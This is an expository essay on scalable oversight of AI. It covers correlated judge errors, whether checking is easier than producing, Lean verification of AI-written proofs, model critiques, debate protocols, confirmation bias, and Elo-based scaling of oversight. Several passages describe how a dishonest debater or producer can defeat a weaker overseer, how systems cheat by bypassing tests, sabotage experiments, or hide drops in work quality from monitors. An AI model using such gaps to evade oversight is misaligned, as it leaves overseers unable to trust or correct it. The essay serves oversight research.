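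With both probes, errors were less correlated in mixed-family pairs than in same-family pairs, but false agreement was only about one percentage point lower with the first probe and slightly higher with the second. Two families had only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average, which made mixed-family pairs look worse. Without those two models, false agreement with the second probe was 8.4% for both kinds of pair, and the reduction with the first probe was still about one point. Which particular models were paired mattered far more, as false agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs.

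Choosing the two models with the least correlated errors could increase false agreement. On simple facts, that pair had a false agreement rate of 4.9%, compared with 0.6% for the best pair. Its models were less accurate, and the resulting increase in the formula's first term outweighed the decrease in the second.

The researchers then trained a detector to take claims that two probes had both accepted and rank them by how likely they were to be false. In the top tenth of the ranking, 31% to 48% of claims were false, compared with 5% to 18% of a random selection. But the detector needed labeled examples from the same dataset and did much worse on new datasets. Reading both models' internal activity worked no better than reading one model's. An accurate truth probe also outperformed the detector, so combining two judges' signals didn't replace having a better judge.

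These models judged fixed claims without reasoning first, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems that reason before answering. Gorbett and colleagues expect errors to be more correlated when one model judges text that another wrote, but they didn't test this. The proof that consistent shared errors can't be detected from the judges' answers doesn't depend on which models they used.

### What would make an overseer's errors independent

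Both tests detect only inconsistent answers, so they miss a mistake that a system makes consistently and its judge makes too. KataGo's failure with loops shows how this could happen. Rotating the board would probably not have exposed the error, because rotation doesn't change a loop. Asking another Go program might not have helped either, since the version that Tseng and colleagues built with a different kind of network also misjudged loops. An amateur would have noticed the error because people learn to count liberties differently.

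An overseer with independent errors can be valuable even if it makes many more of them. Suppose a system accepts 5% of false claims. A judge that accepts 10% of them, and whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the system's, exposes a quarter of the system's errors. A judge that accepts 30%, but whose errors are uncorrelated with the system's, exposes 70%. However, if the second judge also rejects 30% of true claims, it will produce many false alarms that somebody will have to investigate.

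The most promising way to make an overseer's errors independent of the system's is to give the overseer evidence that the system didn't use. Someone who reruns an experiment or visits the site can discover that a report is wrong even if its reasoning is persuasive and consistent. A proof checker such as Lean only applies fixed rules, so a language model's misconceptions about mathematics don't affect it, though people still have to check that the formal statement matches the claim they care about. Debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers, works only if one can detect the other's mistakes.

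Training a system until a judge approves its answers tends to make the system's errors more correlated with the judge's, because it removes the errors the judge can detect and leaves the ones it misses. Keeping one judge's verdicts out of training would avoid this.

Models from different makers don't necessarily make independent errors, so an organization has to measure how often their errors overlap. It could give the system and the overseer claims it knows to be false and count how many both accept. A precise estimate takes many claims. If the system accepts 5% of them, 1,000 false claims will produce only about 50 errors. If the overseer catches half of those, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 64%. The test claims also have to resemble the mistakes the system makes in real work, which the organization may not know.

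## Whether checking is easier than producing

An overseer that makes different mistakes from the system can help only if it can judge the system's work. Many proposals for scalable oversight assume that judging work takes less skill than doing it, so an overseer could supervise a system much more capable than itself. Computer science has an exact version of this claim, but researchers disagree about how far the looser version holds for ordinary work.

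### Problems with short certificates

The number 8,051 is 83 × 97. Finding these factors by trying each prime number in turn takes 23 divisions, but confirming them takes one multiplication. Adding two digits to the number can make this search about ten times as long, while adding little to the work of multiplying.

The pair of factors is a certificate, a short piece of information that lets someone confirm an answer without repeating the search. A filled-in sudoku grid is another. A person can confirm it by checking that the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes each contain every digit from 1 to 9 once, and that the original clues are unchanged.

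NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time (a number of steps limited by a fixed power of the question's length). P is the class of problems that a program can solve that quickly without a certificate. If the widely believed conjecture P ≠ NP is true, some problems in NP are much harder to solve than to check. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objects that people infer too much from this. NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check, so the conjecture doesn't show that checking is easy elsewhere.

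The definition also guarantees certificates only for "yes" answers. A filled-in grid proves that a puzzle has a solution, but proving that a very large puzzle has none may require ruling out every possible grid. Similarly, an input that makes a program crash is a certificate that the program has a bug, but there is usually no such certificate that it has none. In theory, then, overseers have more hope of confirming errors than of certifying that none remain.

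Anyone who can reliably answer a yes-or-no question can check someone else's answer by working out their own and comparing the two, so checking is never harder for them than producing. A weaker overseer can't use this method, because it can't do what the more capable system did.

### The claim for ordinary work

The claim about ordinary work is that people can often judge whether something meets a standard with less effort than they would need to make something that good. Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, defends a version of this claim about errors, which is that judging a bug someone points out is easier than finding it. Suppose a 10,000-line program crashes whenever a customer's name is blank. Finding this bug might mean reading the whole program, but a reviewer who is told about it only has to leave the name blank and see whether the program crashes.

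Christiano makes the same argument about security. Telling whether software has a security hole is very hard, but confirming a correct report of one is usually easy, and AI systems could write the reports. Model-written critiques and debate rely on this idea. KataGo's weakness with loops is a good example. The search for it took about six GPU-years, but an amateur can now confirm it in a single game.

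Fixing reported errors doesn't show that the work is sound. An AI can report bugs and a programmer can fix them for months without either learning how many remain. Each fix may also cause a new problem.

Christiano challenged skeptics to find software with a flaw that people can't confirm even after someone explains it. Wentworth replied that people would rarely notice such cases even if they were common, because noticing one means confirming the flaw. He suggested jury trials as indirect evidence, since a jury may decide wrongly even after a lawyer explains what is wrong with the other side's case. But juries can go wrong for other reasons, so this evidence is weak. An experiment could provide stronger evidence by having experts who know which flaws are real count how many of them novices accept after an explanation.

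### Halting programs and household goods

In Wentworth's mathematical counterexample, the task is to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Writing one is trivial, but checking is impossible in general, because no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts.

It can be hard to tell whether a program halts, but Christiano thought this had little to do with delegating work, because an overseer who can't tell can send the program back and ask for one that obviously halts. He compared it to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile delivered is 6.0000001 inches tall, measuring it is difficult, but the customer can just ask for a taller one.

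An overseer can often make its own job easier by sending back any work that comes without a certificate, meaning extra information that makes the work easy to check. For example, anyone can make a number with exactly two prime factors, such as 8,051, by multiplying two primes, but someone who receives only the result has to factor it to check. Checking becomes easy if the overseer requires the factors too. An overseer that insists on certificates will, however, reject some sound work that has none.

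Wentworth answered that the producer may be trying to deceive the overseer. Such a producer will deliver a program that seems certain to run forever but eventually halts, rather than a borderline case that looks doubtful. Christiano expected that someone else could then point out the trick, so the question is again whether people can judge flaws that others explain to them.

In everyday life people often can't say what the certificate would be. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) writes that he thinks if he researched almost any of his purchases in depth, such as his keyboard, desk or refrigerator, he would find faults that make his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. Because buyers don't know what to look for, manufacturers gain little by fixing these faults. In the comments he gives the example of a badly placed screen. People don't notice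 that they bend their necks to see it, and later they can't tell why their necks hurt.

He expects the same to happen if people delegate AI safety research to AI systems. The work would look good but be bad in ways that the people who delegated it wouldn't know to check for.

Some failures are hard to explain even after they happen. Wentworth imagines a product that works only if all 100 workers do their part correctly. If it fails, the worker who built one connector still doesn't know whether that connector caused the failure.

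Wentworth also attributes most inefficiency in the world to the difficulty of checking, but share prices don't support that very well. Palm's overpricing was easy to confirm, yet it lasted because traders couldn't borrow enough shares to sell short. Wentworth's evidence about household goods comes from his own impressions. He thinks the claim could be tested, but says it would take a lot of work because someone would have to research many products in depth. One commenter had the opposite experience, mostly finding clever ideas when learning more about popular products.

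### Easier, or easy enough

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that Wentworth had answered a different claim. Shah believes that checking is easier than producing. Most people, for example, can tell that a chair is comfortable, but very few could make one. The household examples only show that checking isn't easy. A hidden fault in a refrigerator would count against Shah's claim only if building a better refrigerator from scratch were easier than noticing the fault.

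Mark Xu, who worked with Christiano at the Alignment Research Center, said that Wentworth had misdescribed Christiano's view. According to Xu, Christiano doesn't think checking is generally easy or that people can always delegate safely. For example, Christiano thinks it is hard to judge whether someone is good at their job. Xu also thought Wentworth had gone from claiming that some properties are hard to check, which is true, to claiming that most important ones are. Wentworth replied that he didn't need the stronger claim, because if safety requires even one property that overseers can't check, such as the absence of strategic deception, they can't safely delegate the work of ensuring it.

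Shah's distinction seems right, but it supports the claim that checking is easier than producing more than it helps overseers. Suppose a report takes 100 hours to write and 20 hours to check properly. Checking is five times easier, but an overseer with two hours still can't do it properly. A customer choosing between buying a chair and making one only needs to know whether checking a chair is easier than making it. An overseer who could never have produced the work can't choose to make it instead, so the check has to be good enough for the decision at hand.

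Shah's case for delegating safety research doesn't depend on checking being easy either. He imagines people who have AI systems twice as smart as themselves and must ensure that systems four times as smart are safe. If their current systems are working against them, he thinks research by humans alone is unlikely to change much, and if those systems are on their side, the extra help can only improve the odds. This argument takes the pace of AI progress as given. If people could slow down, it would matter a great deal whether they could tell which situation they were in, and Shah agrees that the difficulty of checking bears on whether to slow down.

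### Sorting research by how people can test it

In an essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) sorts research by the tests available for checking it. The easiest research to judge aims to raise a measurable number, such as the speed of a program. Ordinary science is harder to judge, but experiments and formal methods such as mathematical proof can still show that a result is wrong. Conceptual research, such as an argument about what goals a future AI system would have, is the hardest to judge. The only test there may be that "humans think about it," which Carlsmith considers comparatively weak.

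Carlsmith is optimistic about automating the large part of alignment research that resembles ordinary science, because people have a good record of judging such work. Finance is one exception, since economists have decades of data and still disagree about how many published anomalies were real pricing errors. Measurable goals can also mislead, because a system may raise its score by cheating, for instance by bypassing the tests its code is supposed to pass.

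People judge conceptual work partly by who produced it. A researcher usually has good reason to think that a colleague is trying to get things right. Similar evidence may be harder to get about an AI system, and the overseer would then have to rely more on the work itself. Yet human experts already disagree about which alignment research is good, even when they trust the people who wrote it.

Carlsmith proposes automating the testable research first and using it to improve the methods for judging the rest. For example, AI systems could run many experiments on oversight and on detecting deception. The plan depends on those methods also working for conceptual questions, where no experiment can confirm the answer. The plan is also harder to carry out if the AI systems are trying to deceive their overseers, since they could sabotage the experiments.

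### The 722 manuscripts

Machine-written mathematics should be comparatively easy to check, since mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof and a computer can test one. OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 covered 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%.

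According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, or about 1,100 hours for 372 results. If a human referee needed 100 hours for each manuscript, checking all 722 would take 72,200 hours, or about 36 years of full-time work. Checking a proof may still be far easier for a mathematician than finding it, but AI now finds the proofs, so referees' time has become the scarce resource.

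Mathematicians may also be unwilling to spend those hours. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reports that a group of professional mathematicians objected to the release (*OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文*, 2026). The group said mathematicians hadn't asked for this work and urged them to stop cooperating with OpenAI.

OpenAI itself announced the sign error behind the three withdrawals and attached an explanation of the gap to each paper. The mistake fits Leike's argument, because a reader who knows which sign is wrong has much less to check than one who starts from the first page. Errors can also spread from one paper to others, as this one did. Another paper in the release, 62 pages long, settles whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that it depends on two other new results from the release, so a referee who checked only those 62 pages wouldn't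 have checked the whole argument.

OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. According to 金融界, the revisions repaired proofs, clarified assumptions, fixed an outdated citation and corrected the statements of results. Leech and colleagues consider repairs like these normal in advanced mathematics.

About 45% of the 722 papers came with some code in Lean, the proof-checking language, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard. None of the three withdrawn papers did. This is very weak evidence that Lean catches errors, because all three withdrawals came from one mistake, and a paper picked at random had about a 55% chance of having no Lean code.

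### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, works the same way whether a proof's author is a person or an AI, honest or not. The overseer doesn't need the evidence about the producer that Carlsmith considers so important for conceptual work.

However, the statement written in Lean may differ from the one the mathematician had in mind. Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* = *c<sup>n</sup>* when *n* is 3 or more. The Lean version is false because it uses the natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement, but nobody could prove it in Lean.

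Lean can miss mistakes in how a claim is translated into a formal theorem. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* begin with the fact that every prime number greater than 2 is odd. They then give a Lean theorem stating that every prime number equal to 4 is odd. No prime equals 4, so the theorem is true and Lean accepts the proof, but the proof doesn't show that any number is odd.

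A completed proof therefore shows that the formal statement is true, but the statement may still be weaker than intended. This matters for the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom recently proved in Lean. These groups are the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and the theorem states that every one of them is on a known list. The list includes the sporadic groups, exceptional cases whose definitions are mostly missing from Mathlib, Lean's carefully reviewed library. Axiom's definitions come from a library written by AI, and the Xena post reports no known case of anyone carefully checking them. According to the post, Axiom's proof is by far the best evidence that the formal statement is right.

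That evidence is strong against a wrong definition that left a real group off the list, because the theorem would be false and the proof would have failed. It is weak against a loose definition that let extra groups onto the list, since the theorem would be weaker than intended but still true, and the proof would still pass.

How much a person has to read to confirm a statement varies enormously.

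| Theorem | What a person must read to know what it says | Size of the work behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros of the zeta function | Nine lines | A 199-page paper |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | A few lines | 13 million lines of code |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions | More than 250,000 lines of code |
| Hodge conjecture (statement only) | Up to 10,000 lines or more | No proof included |

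The result in the top row, from OpenAI's release, is that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros govern how evenly the prime numbers are spaced. The formal statement uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, so Leech and colleagues see little room for it to mean something else. A mathematician who knows Lean can read nine lines and trust a 199-page argument, which is about as large an advantage as a checker could hope for. In the Hodge row, most of the reading is for definitions that Mathlib doesn't have yet.

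Even when the statement is right, someone has to run the check. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He finished the check only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran the code in isolation, because code written by an AI could in principle delete a user's files.

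Lean's kernel can have bugs too. Xena mentions one in 2026 that affected soundness, the guarantee that Lean never accepts a false theorem. A dishonest or careless author could also add the desired conclusion as an axiom, an assumption that needs no proof. Reviewers can guard against both problems by allowing only a short list of standard axioms and repeating the check with a second kernel that other programmers wrote. A weak overseer can run these tests without understanding the proof.

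Comparing the formal statements with the original problems still takes a person who understands the mathematics. Four days after OpenAI's release, according to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed that they matched. By November 12, Xena had counted 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, and in about 38 of these, or 13%, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper is on Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI described the code only as accompanying the papers and never claimed that it always covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw only that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed that it did.

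With AI, proving a theorem in Lean takes much less work. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, the mathematician Mitchell Taylor (2026) uses AI to check his own papers in Lean and gives instructions for anyone with a subscription to a leading model. An author who does this knows what the theorem was supposed to say, so he can compare the Lean statement with it more easily than outsiders reading hundreds of machine-written papers can. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, several of Lean's leading users (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) support a large, coordinated program but warn that a rushed one would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage.

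Overseers can test a formal statement without reading the proof. Trying zeros in the two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem shows that it fails to exclude them. Asking for an example that meets a theorem's conditions would expose the problem with the theorem about primes equal to 4, since no such primes exist. A statement that passes these tests may still be wrong.

Outside mathematics, writing the statement to be proved can be most of the problem. Wentworth imagines that an AI gives him a formal proof that a certain refrigerator is best for him by his own long-term values. A computer could check every step. But the proof would have to start from a description of his values, and he doesn't understand them well enough to tell a correct description from a wrong one. A proof that an AI system is safe would need a definition of safety, and the system's overseers would have to judge that definition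 themselves.

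## How oversight performs as the capability gap grows

If judging a reported flaw is easier than finding one, AI systems can search for errors while the overseer decides which reports are correct. Model-written critiques and debate both work this way.

### Model-written critiques

A critic is a language model that reads a question and an answer and lists problems with the answer, quoting the part each problem refers to. The overseer reads the answer and the list, decides which criticisms are justified, and rates or rejects the answer.

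In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 to review code this way. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written code and describe each one, so the researchers would know which bugs a good critique should mention. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these ratings to train the critic through reinforcement learning from human feedback.

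The critic caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors reviewing the code without help. The contractors typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred the critic's reviews to human ones 63% of the time. However, people had already caught all of these errors, so this result is weak evidence about errors that people overlook.

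Another experiment addresses that question more directly. The researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a human had rated flawless. People then reviewed the answers the critic had flagged, using its critiques. They lowered the ratings of 24% substantially and changed the rest little. Second reviewers who worked without critiques substantially lowered the ratings of only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison doesn't show how much the critiques helped people see errors, because the reviewers with critiques saw only flagged answers and the critiques also influenced them.

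The critic also invented bugs more often than people did. Longer lists of complaints included more real bugs but also more invented ones. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones, so the people contributed mainly by removing false alarms, which becomes more valuable as real errors become rarer. McAleese and colleagues tested only short pieces of code and didn't study bugs spread over many lines, which are harder to explain to a reviewer.

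### Debate with a weaker judge

In a debate, two models defend opposite answers to a question. Each writes an argument, reads the other's and replies, usually for a fixed number of rounds. A weaker judge then reads the exchange and picks an answer. If developers used debate for training, they would reward the winner. They hope lying would lose, because an opponent needs to expose only one false step.

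*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One model submits a large change to a program, and a second says that a function returns the wrong value. The first model traces the calculation and cites a library's documentation. The second replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge can settle the dispute by looking up the version, without understanding the rest of the program.

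*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early test. Debaters argued for three rounds about questions on science-fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked the genuine quotes. For comparison, judges also questioned a single adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time. The table shows how often the judges chose correctly.

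| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The researchers then made the models more persuasive by having them write several arguments and keeping the one a judge would probably like best. This made judges more accurate when models debated each other, but less accurate when a single model advised them. Persuasiveness helped debaters more when they defended the right answer.

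These judges had the skill they needed but lacked information, which a debater could supply by quoting the story. Because the quotes were verified, they gave the judge some ground truth. Quotes help much less when the judge has all the facts but can't follow the reasoning.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds of gap on nine tasks, with 128 questions each. Debate helped when only the debaters could read the source article. In mathematics, logic and science, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw, weaker judges did little or no better with a debate than alone. Debate beat a single adviser on every task, but Kenton and colleagues point out that the adviser was easy to beat because it was wrong half the time.

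In another test, the adviser chose which answer to defend, as a real system would. Judges believed it equally often whether its answer was right or wrong, so training it on their verdicts could have reinforced its mistakes. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, judges rejected wrong answers much more often but also accepted right ones slightly less often.

All the models in both studies are now old, and neither study trained the debaters by rewarding them for winning. They are therefore better evidence about what a judge needs than about how well debate would work with current systems.

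### Flaws that nobody can locate

A dishonest debater can sometimes win even though everyone knows the argument is wrong. Suppose the debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Fast tests show that the number isn't prime, but they don't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater divides the range in which the smaller factor must lie into ten intervals and claims that each contains no factor. One of these ten claims must be false, but to find out which, the honest debater would have to factor the number, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. If the honest debater has to challenge one interval, they will usually pick the wrong one and lose.

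Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One model, the prover, makes a claim and divides its argument into parts. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each part is true. The prover then picks a part and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with ever smaller parts until a person can judge one directly. The prover earns a reward only for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors.

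In the example, the estimator gives each interval a 90% chance of containing no factor. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it will probably pick an interval without one, and the estimate will be only ten points too low. If the prover divides that interval into ten again, the next estimate will be only about one point too low. The prover earns very little, and the estimator wins without knowing where the flaw is.

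The estimator has to be efficient relative to the prover, but it doesn't have to be accurate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can achieve this efficiency, on average, with computation comparable to the prover's. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem.

The required computation grows in proportion to *q* × 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of parts in each division. This factor is 128 for two parts and about 11 billion for ten, so the theorem is practical only for arguments that divide into a few parts at a time.

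An honest prover can also lose. If a true claim depends on all ten of its parts, the whole claim could still be false under the same 90% estimates, because one of the ten could be wrong every time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be stable, meaning that if each part has at most probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρε*, where *ρ* is fairly small.

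Suppose two thirds of all studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so *ρ* is 4. For the claim with ten essential parts, *ρ* is 10. The procedure rejects claims that have only unstable arguments, which protects the overseer from false claims but also excludes some true ones.

### Judges who know the system's answer

Judges in debate experiments often don't know which answer the system prefers. Real overseers usually do, and most also know that the system is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when overseers know both.

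In one experiment, 192 people each answered four questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They got 55% right on their own and 71% right after questioning an AI assistant that they knew was usually, but not always, right. The assistant's first answers were right 75% of the time, so people would have done better by accepting all of them. Half the participants had first read arguments for both answers. They did better than the others when the assistant was wrong, but the improvement in overall accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

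The second experiment gave 106 freelancers more time. After reading an answer by GPT-4, they spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online. They answered 48 questions each and were right 74% of the time, or 73% if they also had an AI-written list of points to check. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. The research raised their confidence in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though by less than when it was right.

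Another ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer and also got 73% right. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few to prove much, but an organization could easily have some reviewers do their research before seeing the system's answer and compare the results.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed the data from the first sandwiching trial, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people and an unreliable assistant did better together than either did alone. On the exam questions, people who sent the assistant more than one message were less likely to be right. This suggests that people did well by answering the questions they already knew and accepting the assistant's answers to the rest. The advantage was real, but this part of it probably depended on people knowing things that the model didn't, so it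 would shrink as the capability gap grew.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* similarly reports that false claims were less persuasive than true ones only when people were already confident of the truth. People mostly ask AI systems about things they are unsure of, where this protection is weakest.

### Advisers who try to agree

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the contest between models with a search for agreement. Two models that disagree look for the specific point their disagreement depends on, and each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. After at most five turns, a weaker judge reads the discussion and decides.

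The study used 620 difficult exam questions that exactly one of the two models initially answered correctly. Judges working alone got only 11–26% right. They averaged 62.1% after collaborative discussions and 49.2% after debates. They got 57.0% right after reading arguments that each model had written without seeing the other's.

The judges contributed almost nothing. The two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted their shared answer more than 99% of the time in the cases the researchers analyzed. So more than a third of the discussions must have ended with both models agreeing on a wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues call these agreement traps. This form of false agreement is particularly harmful here because the discussion removes the disagreement that could have warned the judge.

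The better model in each pair was right 64.6% of the time without any discussion, so an overseer who knew which model was better would have been right slightly more often by always choosing its answer than by using the method. The method assumes that both models are trying to find the truth. It helped the weakest judges most, while stronger judges did slightly better with debate. It may be a good way for a weak overseer to get answers from two honest models, but it gives the overseer little independent control over them.

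### Checks that don't depend on the gap

Zhang and colleagues instead treat a review as an interactive proof, in which a limited checker questions a far more powerful system. Each check must have a known maximum chance of passing a false claim, however the system responds. The overseer accepts the claim after enough passes and rejects it after one failure. The limit on false acceptances holds even if the system has unlimited computing power, so a larger capability gap doesn't weaken it.

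Adding checks catches more false claims but also rejects more true ones. Suppose an organization accepts a claim only if it passes several independent checks. A false claim passes each check half the time. A true claim passes each check 98% of the time, failing the rest because the system answers badly or the reviewer makes a mistake. The organization wants to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. Four checks would accept 6.3% of false claims, which is too many. Five would meet both targets, accepting 3.1% of false claims and 90.4% of true ones. Six would accept only 88.6% of true claims. If fatigue lowers the pass rate for true claims from 98% to 97%, no number of checks meets both targets.

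This approach works only for tasks that have such checks, like the conference schedule or multiplying two large matrices, where random numbers can be used to test the product. Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations on difficult exam questions, which lack such guarantees, by having one language model question another's answers. The answers that passed without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models, but not for others.

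### Measuring success against the gap

These studies mostly test a few judges on fixed tasks. Engels asks how oversight changes across a range of abilities, using four games in which an overseer plays against the system it oversees. Each model plays both roles and gets a separate Elo rating for each. If the overseer's rating is *O* and the system's is *S*, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*S* − *O*)/400</sup>).

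Equal ratings give 50%, and a 400-point deficit gives 9%.

The study distinguishes a model's skill in one game from its general ability, which it measures with ratings from a website where people vote on chatbots' replies. It proposes that models below some level of general ability can't play the game at all, and that above this level skill rises with general ability until a model plays as well as the game allows, then stays flat. In tic-tac-toe, for example, two perfect players always draw, however intelligent they are. Results from a simple counting game with a known winning strategy roughly fit this pattern, with some irregularities among the weaker models.

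The table shows the estimated success rates when the system is 400 points ahead of the overseer in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models have argued | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Decide whether a program contains a planted flaw | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI system contained in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

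Debate looks best mainly because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The figures are also extrapolated from models at most 274 Elo points apart, on the assumption that the fitted lines continue in the same direction. Elo ratings can badly mispredict results against a specialized opponent, as when KataGo lost to a novice-level adversary.

### A chain of overseers

An overseer could supervise a slightly stronger system instead of supervising a much stronger one directly. Once that system is trusted, it could supervise the next, and so on. The chain works only if every step succeeds.

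Suppose the final system is 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability. Suppose also that each point of general ability adds one point of skill both as overseer and as the system being overseen, and that the overseer has a 400-point advantage when the two sides are equally able. If the first overseer supervises the final system directly, the gap cancels the advantage and the overseer succeeds half the time. If it instead supervises a system halfway between them, which then supervises the final system, the gap at each step is only 200 points, so the overseer at each step is 200 points ahead.

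| Steps | Gap at each step | Overseer's lead | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 133 | 267 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 100 | 300 | 85% | 52% |

Adding a step makes each step easier but creates another chance to fail. Two steps are best here, and ten would succeed only 31% of the time. Even when the capability gap at each step is tiny, the overseer's lead can't exceed 400 points, so each step fails at least one time in eleven. The calculation also assumes the steps are independent. In practice, an overseer that misses an error at one step might pass it on to the next.

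### Why the slopes matter more than the gap

The slope of each line is how many points of game skill a model gains per point of general ability. The next table keeps the 400-point gap and uses direct supervision. In every row, the overseer starts with a 400-point advantage over an equally able system. Both sides then gain 1,000 points of general ability.

| Overseer's slope | System's slope | Success at first | Success after both improve |
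|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 76% | 98% |

The gap is the same throughout the table, but the results after both sides improve range from 5% to 98%. An organization that keeps its overseers a fixed distance behind its best system can therefore gain or lose control over time, depending on the task. The slopes also determine how much the gap matters. If greater ability doesn't help the system in the game, its slope is zero and a larger gap makes no difference.

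The overseer's slope was steeper than the system's in three of the four games, but the system's was steeper in Backdoor Code. More capable debaters had about the same ratings as less capable ones, while more capable judges had higher ratings. However, Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions didn't get harder. The better judges may have just known more of the answers, which wouldn't help with questions they couldn't answer themselves.

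A favorable slope also doesn't guarantee success. Wargames had one, yet its success rate was the lowest of the four. The system's rating there hardly changed with its general ability, so the capability gap probably explains little of that result. The overseer started too far behind, and a steeper slope helps only after the overseer has caught up.

### Mistakes that show only in groups

Critics, debates and random checks all examine one output at a time. If a system conceals its mistakes well enough, each output may look acceptable even when the average quality is lower than it should be. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that comparing matched groups of tasks revealed a drop in the quality of a model's work that its monitors had mostly missed.

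Investors can detect anomalies in the same way. Suppose some feature of a share predicts an extra return of 0.5% a month, but the share's return typically varies by 12% from month to month. An investor watching only that share would need about 190 years of data before the extra return reached two standard errors. In a portfolio of many such shares, much of the unrelated variation cancels out. If the portfolio's return varies by 3% a month, 12 years are enough. The investor can find the pattern and trade on it without knowing which shares are mispriced.

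Overseers need many tasks to detect a small drop in a model's performance on a particular subject. If a model succeeds at 80% of ordinary tasks but only 70% of tasks on some sensitive subject, any single failure on that subject looks like an ordinary one. With 25 tasks in each group, the ten-point difference is smaller than its standard error. It takes about 150 tasks per group for the difference to reach two standard errors, and about 3,300 if the drop is only two points.

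Comparing a system's performance on two groups of tasks works only if the groups are equally difficult and the overseer can score the work, for example using tests with known answers. The overseer also has to guess which kinds of task to compare. Someone who tries many groupings will find some differences by chance, as researchers do when they test many stock predictors. If the system performs equally badly on both groups, the comparison will show no difference.

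A real difference in performance between groups of tasks doesn't show whether the system concealed its mistakes or found one group harder. It also doesn't identify which outputs are bad, and an overseer usually has to decide whether to use a particular piece of work. The overseer can, however, review everything in the weaker group more carefully or give those tasks to another system.
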